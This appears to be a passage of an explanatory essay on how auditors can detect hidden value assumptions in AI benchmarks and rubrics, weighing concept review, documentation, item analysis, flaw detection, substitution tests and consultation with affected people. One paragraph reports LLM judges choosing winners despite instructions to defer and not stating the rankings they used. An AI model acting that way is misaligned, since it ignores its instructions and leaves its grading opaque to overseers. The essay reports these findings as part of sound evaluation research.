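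Groups' demands can also conflict. A filter that follows disabled Americans' preferences would remove compliments that many disabled Indians enjoy. Letting each user choose a setting resolves only some of these conflicts. Chance and colleagues cite a study in which one participant objected to an on/off switch for the n-word. Such a switch can't separate abuse from friendly use, so Black users who turned it on would have both filtered out.

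These difficulties weaken some complaints more than others. DisaBench's annotators agreed most about physical danger and stereotypes, and nobody needs a representative survey to know that a chatbot shouldn't tell a blind person to touch a hot pan. When a group is divided, as it is over pity, a single label misrepresents some of its members, so a developer would do better to publish the split or let users choose. Disagreement within a group is a poor reason to leave the decision to outsiders, who also disagree among themselves and usually have less at stake.

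## Which procedures can detect value presuppositions in benchmarks and rubrics?

Suppose a company grades its customer-service chatbot with the earlier rubric that rewards warmth, and 5 of the 20 points go to any answer that "uses a warm, natural tone". When a user asks how to return a broken kettle, an effusive answer with the right steps gets 20 points and a plain answer with the same steps gets 15, so the rubric treats a difference in tone as a difference in quality.

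Audits of preference data start from recorded choices. A rubric has none, so an auditor has to work from its wording, its documentation, the scores it produces or the people it affects. Researchers have proposed procedures for each, but some would miss the problem with the kettle rubric, and one could easily make it worse.

### From the concept to the score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a procedure that social scientists use to measure contested concepts. It separates four things that AI researchers often run together:

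1. the background concept, meaning everything people understand by a word
2. the systematised concept, an explicit definition of which observable features count and how they add up
3. the instrument, such as annotation guidelines, a classifier or a scoring rule
4. the measurements that the instrument produces

An auditor writes down all four and asks at each step what the makers left out, and why.

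Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning one. They narrow it to a definition by choosing some groups (women, people over 40 and disabled people) and some patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The score is the number of times these patterns occur. They then have to choose annotators, who might be sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers. The definition involves most of the value judgments. Choosing three groups gives all the others lower priority, and a disabled reviewer might object that the list of patterns doesn't include calling disabled people "inspirational".

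Wallach and colleagues also describe seven kinds of evidence about whether scores measure what they are meant to. The two most useful for finding values are whether people dispute the definition of what is being measured and what happens when someone acts on the scores. For instance, a filter that uses scores for demeaning text might block answers to disabled users who want help writing about their own lives. Checking a new test against an established one is less useful here, because the two will agree if they share an assumption.

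StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, do badly in this kind of review. Their developers started with a broad definition and did not refine it before turning to crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

The auditor would ask the kettle rubric's author what "warm" means. If the author writes "expresses sympathy and sounds enthusiastic", users who prefer plain answers can see the assumption and object to it. If the author writes "acknowledges the problem and doesn't blame the customer", a plain answer can earn the points. But if the author and the auditor have the same idea of warmth, they may both think the word needs no definition.

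Bean and colleagues applied a similar check on a large scale, with 29 experts examining the definitions, tasks, metrics and claims of 445 benchmarks. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks define what they measure. Since 47.8% of those definitions are contested, the share with a contested definition or none at all is

0.218 + 0.782 × 0.478 ≈ 0.59

This is approximate, because the experts agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them reviewed (0.52, corrected for chance). The review also covers only papers from six academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

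Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the concept, measure only that concept, sample tasks representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, guard against models having seen the items, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. Some of the detailed advice concerns values. Makers should state which aspects of a concept they exclude, describe their raters' demographics, and choose metrics that preserve disagreement over subjective labels. Still, a team could complete the whole checklist for a harmlessness benchmark without explaining why it chose one view of harm over another.

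### What the makers wrote down

Documentation is the easiest place to look. The best-known format is the datasheet, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what others should use it for. An auditor looking for value presuppositions would first check who the annotators were and exactly what instructions they received. If the company's instructions for the kettle rubric included three examples of warm answers, all beginning "Oh no, I'm so sorry to hear that!", the auditor would know which style the author had in mind.

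When a language model does the grading, the auditor also needs its records. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) recommends logging the judge's reason for each verdict and reporting how much of the variation in scores comes from the judge. If the logged reason for withholding the 5 points is repeatedly "lacks enthusiasm", the auditor can see that the judge is treating warmth as enthusiasm, even if the rubric's author never defined warmth.

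However, dataset makers often leave out the relevant parts of the documentation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 71.52% of 6,758 datasets had no dataset card, the short description meant to accompany a dataset. Of the existing cards, 68% had some content in the section describing the dataset, but only 9% had any in the section on considerations for using it.

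Popular datasets have much more complete documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. This is encouraging, since popular datasets affect the most models. But a completed section can still be uninformative about values. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset makers nearly always described their data, rarely named who had paid for it, and never analysed how its use might affect the people in it. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) reports that only 3.56% of scientific papers presenting datasets describe the annotators. Even in medical imaging, where the annotators' expertise matters, the share was only 8.64%.

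Checklists make these gaps easier to count. *TEDI* (2025) turns documentation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document mentions annotators' demographics, feedback from annotators or an audit. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assesses 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. A benchmark gets 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for only mentioning the issue and 0 otherwise. At least two of the researchers reviewed each benchmark and had to agree on the scores. MMLU came last with a weighted average of 5.5, while GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, scored 11.0.

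One of BetterBench's 46 criteria is directly relevant because it covers whether developers document their normative assumptions. But BetterBench gives every criterion the same weight, so developers who don't disclose their assumptions can make up the points by commenting their code. Equal weighting is itself a judgement about what matters in a benchmark, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could exploit it by meeting the easy criteria. They also left out positionality statements, in which researchers describe how their backgrounds may have influenced their work, to avoid pressing anyone to reveal sensitive information. That is a good reason, but without such statements readers may not learn that an author assumed, for example, that everybody likes enthusiasm.

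Documentation can only record choices that somebody noticed. An author who thinks everyone values warmth won't list that as an assumption, so an auditor who reads only the datasheet won't find it.

### Comparing results item by item

A total score can hide large differences between models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models whose totals differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at a type of logic puzzle. As in the earlier example with algebra and statistics, which model scores higher depends on how many items of each kind the benchmark's makers included.

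Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to publish every model's result on every item. Their repository, OpenEval, already has more than 8 million responses to items from 64 datasets. With such data, an auditor can calculate each item's difficulty, which is the average score across models, and its discrimination, which is the correlation between models' scores on that item and their totals on all the others. If discrimination is negative, models that do well elsewhere tend to get the item wrong, so it may be ambiguous or have a faulty answer key. A contested key could also make discrimination negative.

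They also grouped 1,000 items from a test of simple deduction by which models got them right. A typical item gives facts such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", and asks what Emily is afraid of. The groups largely matched the animal in the answer. Success therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, as well as on deduction, and reading the items would not have revealed this.

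Test designers check whether an item treats groups differently by looking for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have unequal chances of answering the item correctly. Testing for it takes three steps.

1. For each group, estimate every person's ability θ and every item's difficulty b from the formula P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).
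2. Pick some items whose relative difficulty is stable across groups, and use these "anchors" to put the groups on the same scale.
3. Compare b between groups for each remaining item, and flag gaps too large to be chance, allowing for the number of items tested.

Someone whose ability is one point above an item's difficulty gets the item right about 73% of the time. If the item is one point harder for another group, equally able people in that group get it right 50% of the time.

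Schools have long used this method, differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, on pupils. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) compares groups such as Black and Hispanic pupils, English learners and pupils with disabilities. One flagged item tests punctuation using sentences about family holidays during a childhood in the Midwest. The flag doesn't show whether the holidays, the sentence structure or something else caused the gap, so someone still has to read the item and come up with an explanation.

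AI researchers have applied the method to languages, with models as the test takers. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same questions in up to 11 languages, using English as the reference. They traced the differences between languages to particular items that became easier or harder in translation, both in school arithmetic problems and in MMLU. On a scale where 1 means the items have the same order of difficulty in every language, arithmetic scored 0.54, and MMLU's subject areas ranged from 0.51 to 0.66. Arithmetic ought to involve fewer contested values than MMLU's questions on law and morality, so many of the differences probably have causes other than values, such as awkward translation. Within MMLU, the order was more similar across languages in science and medicine (0.65) than in other subjects (0.56),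 which is a weak sign that culture has some effect.

The same idea works for rubrics if one treats the criteria as items and compares graders. *Rating the Raters* (2026) did this with nine language models and ten questions about hate speech. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model was significantly stricter or more lenient than expected. To audit the kettle rubric, one could ask autistic and non-autistic people to grade the same plain answers. Suppose both groups say that 90% of the answers list the right steps, but autistic graders call 60% of them warm and non-autistic graders only 30%. A general difference in strictness can't explain the gap, so "warm" must mean something different to the two groups.

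Differences in ratings between groups of graders are strong evidence of a value presupposition, but finding them requires many graders and a record of their groups. Comparing groups also can't detect an assumption that they share or a topic that the benchmark leaves out.

### Looking for badly written criteria

Several new tools check a rubric's wording automatically. *PReMISE* has three LLM judges vote on whether each criterion measures one behaviour, is consistent, depends only on what the grader can see, is concrete enough to apply, and makes clear when it applies. These requirements are sensible, but none concerns values. In the earlier rubric about the father who keeps falling, an answer loses 6 points if it "encourages the family to overrule him". That criterion would probably pass all five checks, although it ranks his autonomy above his family's duty.

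RIFT, a list of common rubric flaws, is broader. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), three experts wrote free-form criticisms of real rubrics, and GPT-5.2 suggested categories for them. The experts then applied the categories to more rubrics, revising the categories until no new kinds of flaw appeared. To use RIFT, an auditor gives an LLM judge the definitions and asks which flaws each criterion has, then which flaws the rubric has as a whole.

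Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied eight of these categories to HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria written by physicians for 525 conversations. They used GPT-5.4 as the main judge and also reported the majority verdict of five judges. RIFT doesn't separate value presuppositions from bad drafting, but its definitions allow a rough separation.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five judges | Value presupposition or bad drafting? |
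|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid: grades the wrong thing, makes a false assumption or is needlessly strict | 65.4% | 55.9% | Can be either |
| Subjective: uses an evaluative word without explaining it | 40.7% | 16.4% | Presupposition, with the judge left to fill it in |
| Non-atomic: bundles several requirements | 29.6% | 11.3% | Mostly drafting |
| Ungrounded: needs a fact check but gives no source | 23.3% | 20.6% | Drafting |
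| Missing criteria: omits something the prompt calls for (share of conversations) | 97.7% | 89.1% | Depends on what is missing |

Redundancy can also matter for values, because a rubric that rewards the same thing twice doubles that thing's weight. A rubric that models can game, or that gives good and bad answers similar scores, usually just measures quality poorly.

The 65.4% in the first row includes criteria that contain factual errors or are too narrow, so it is not the share of criteria that impose contested values. The rates also depend heavily on the judge, with the share of non-atomic criteria ranging from 11.4% to 29.6%. The judges' agreement about which criteria had a given flaw was between 0.08 and 0.30, where 0 is chance, although the same models agreed well (0.74 to 0.88) when they graded answers. No clinicians labelled the flaws, so nobody knows which judge is most accurate.

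Dixit and Hosseini tested whether bundling affects scores. For example, they would split a criterion that gives 6 points for at least one of three warnings into three criteria worth 2 points each, then regrade the same answers. An answer with one warning would drop from 6 points to 2. Such changes moved scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations, but the ranking of six models stayed the same. As they point out, "at least one of" may be what the criterion's author intended. If a physician thinks one warning is enough and three would only frighten the patient, splitting the criterion overrides that medical and moral judgement.

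RIFT should flag "uses a warm, natural tone" as subjective, and perhaps as non-atomic because warm and natural are different qualities. The obvious fix is to replace it with "opens by expressing sympathy" for 3 points and "uses informal language" for 2, which removes the flags because both criteria are concrete and easy to grade. But the new rubric always penalises the plain answer, whereas a broad-minded judge could have given it the points under the old one.

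### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor can also change one part of the evaluation, keep everything else fixed and see whether the result changes.

The weights are the easiest part to change. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* describes a check for two answers, A and B. For each criterion, let x be positive if A does better, negative if B does better and zero if they are equal. Then find the lowest and highest values of

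w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

over all the sets of weights w that the rubric's authors would accept. If both values are positive, A wins whatever the weights, and if both are negative, B wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the plain answer about the kettle mentions the refund deadline and the effusive one doesn't. If the authors would accept making warmth worth either more or less than the deadline, neither answer wins until somebody ranks friendliness against useful information.

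LLM judges often choose a winner anyway. In the same paper, six models with reasoning switched off picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, although they were instructed to defer. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, worked from the answers themselves under a rubric with no rule for trade-offs. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, it failed to state the ranking it had relied on.

Grading an answer before and after changing it can show what a rubric rewards or ignores. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single medical error in an otherwise unchanged answer and graded both versions. Clinicians who reviewed a sample thought that about 80% of the errors would affect diagnosis or treatment, yet scores often stayed the same. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score. Grading detected errors in facts that the rubric explicitly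 covered, but tended to miss errors that the rubric's writers hadn't anticipated.

The method needs little adaptation to detect values. An auditor could rewrite 100 plain answers in an effusive style, check that the facts haven't changed, and grade both sets. If the effusive versions score 4 points higher on average, the style raises scores by that amount under the rubric. The auditor still has to think of testing that style, a weakness this method shares with the rubrics that Farrow and colleagues tested.

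The most direct way to test whose values a score reflects is to replace the graders or the rubric. For example, grading the same models by a Christian standard of flourishing lowered all their scores and changed their ranking. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* replaces individual raters' scores in MultiPref, a dataset in which raters scored answers on separate criteria and also chose an overall favourite. The test covers comparisons where one answer scored better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With the rater's own criterion scores, the rater had chosen the other answer in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. With the average of other raters' scores, this rose to 28.8%. Using a single other rater's scores also raised disagreement by about 29 percentage points, so averaging wasn't the cause.

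That is a large effect, though it may not be due to values alone. People who like an answer may raise all its criterion scores to match, which would make the 0.6% artificially low. The replacements also weren't chosen from a different group, and some may just have been careless. To separate values from noise, an auditor should also swap in other members of the original group. Suppose a new panel of people who prefer plain language awards the 5 points for warmth to 60% of the plain answers, and the original panel to 20%. Plain answers then gain

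(0.6 − 0.2) × 5 = 2 points

on average. If two random halves of the original panel differ by only 0.3 points, most of the gain comes from who is grading.

### Asking the people affected

All the procedures so far assume the rubric should include a warmth criterion. But a user might say that tone shouldn't earn points, or that the rubric should reward answers whose steps are easy to find.

Wallach and colleagues argue that their framework makes such conversations easier because people can debate a definition without understanding the code that applies it. An auditor could show users the definition of warmth in plain words, with examples of answers that pass and fail, and ask what is wrong or missing. This is better done before the definition is fixed, because people consulted only at the end may reasonably feel excluded. The disabled contributors to DisaBench went further and wrote the categories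 of harm themselves. The developer should also publish the objections it rejected, with reasons, so that outsiders can judge whether it took the consultation seriously.

Participation is slow and fairly expensive, and the participants may not be representative. But it is the best way to find problems the auditor hasn't imagined.

### Choosing between the procedures

The costs below are rough.

| Procedure | What it detects | Cost | Blind spot |
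|---|---|---|---|
| Concept review | Missing, vague or contested definitions | Some expert time | Assumptions that author and reviewer share |
| Documentation | Choices that the makers recorded | Very low for the auditor | Choices they didn't notice or disclose |
| Item-level analysis | Items or criteria that work differently for different groups | Many results, with group labels | Shared assumptions and missing topics |
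| Rubric flaw detection | Vague, rigid or bundled criteria | Low, since a model does the work | Clearly written value judgements |
| Changing the weights | Verdicts that depend on an unstated ranking | Very low once criterion scores exist | Bias in the criteria themselves |
| Changing the answers | Features that the rubric rewards or ignores | Moderate, for rewriting and checking | Features nobody thinks of changing |
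| Changing the graders or the rubric | Scores that depend on whose standard applies | High, for a second panel or rubric | Values that both groups hold |
| Review by affected people | Criteria that are missing or shouldn't exist | High, in pay and time | The views of people who weren't invited |

A small team could ask for definitions and vary the weights in an afternoon, then spend its money on a second panel for the few criteria that look most contestable. Flaw detection also takes few resources, but finding no flaws is poor evidence that a rubric is neutral.

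### Does the auditor need a standard too?

A sceptic can object that every audit relies on values of its own. Someone who calls the kettle rubric unfair to people who like plain answers must believe that those people's preference deserves equal treatment. A judge that uses RIFT to call a criterion "misaligned" relies on a standard for what the criterion should have measured. Even the decision to compare autistic with non-autistic graders, rather than left-handed with right-handed ones, reflects a belief about which differences matter.

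Detecting a value presupposition doesn't require judging it to be wrong. "Plain answers gain 2 points when this panel grades them" is a factual finding, and a manager who prefers effusive chatbots can accept it and keep the rubric. Betz uses similar conditional findings to defend value-free science. This separation of detection from judgment works well for substitution tests, which show that a score depends on the standard used without implying that the original standard or its substitute is right.

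Auditors have to decide which comparisons to make. An auditor who never thinks about religion won't try a religious rubric, and nobody can test every group. Using auditors with different views helps, because one may notice what another takes for granted, but somebody still has to choose the auditors.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that evaluations contain hidden decisions about whose harms matter and which cultural norms deserve respect, and that companies present these decisions as technical matters. Official technical standards involve such decisions too, but bodies like the International Organization for Standardization have rules for voting, balancing the interests represented and dealing with opposing views. AI evaluations draw on the authority of such standards without going through that process. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to ensure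 that subject experts and the people affected help agree on standards before anyone builds the evaluations.

For an audit, this would mean letting outsiders propose groups to compare, see the results and challenge the conclusions. Giving affected people a say is itself a value, but people who disagree about warmth may well agree on this one, just as rival parties can accept the same election rules. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks the company alone should decide. Abdu and Jacobs are also cautious about how much the process can achieve, since industry has often had an outsized role in setting standards.

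An audit can also make a rubric seem more trustworthy than it is. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports seven faults in software for checking benchmarks, including one that the researchers introduced while fixing another. It warns that the published figures look the same whether an audit checked the right places and found no problem or checked the wrong ones. A company that announces "no bias found" in its kettle rubric should therefore also publish which groups' graders it compared and which it didn't.
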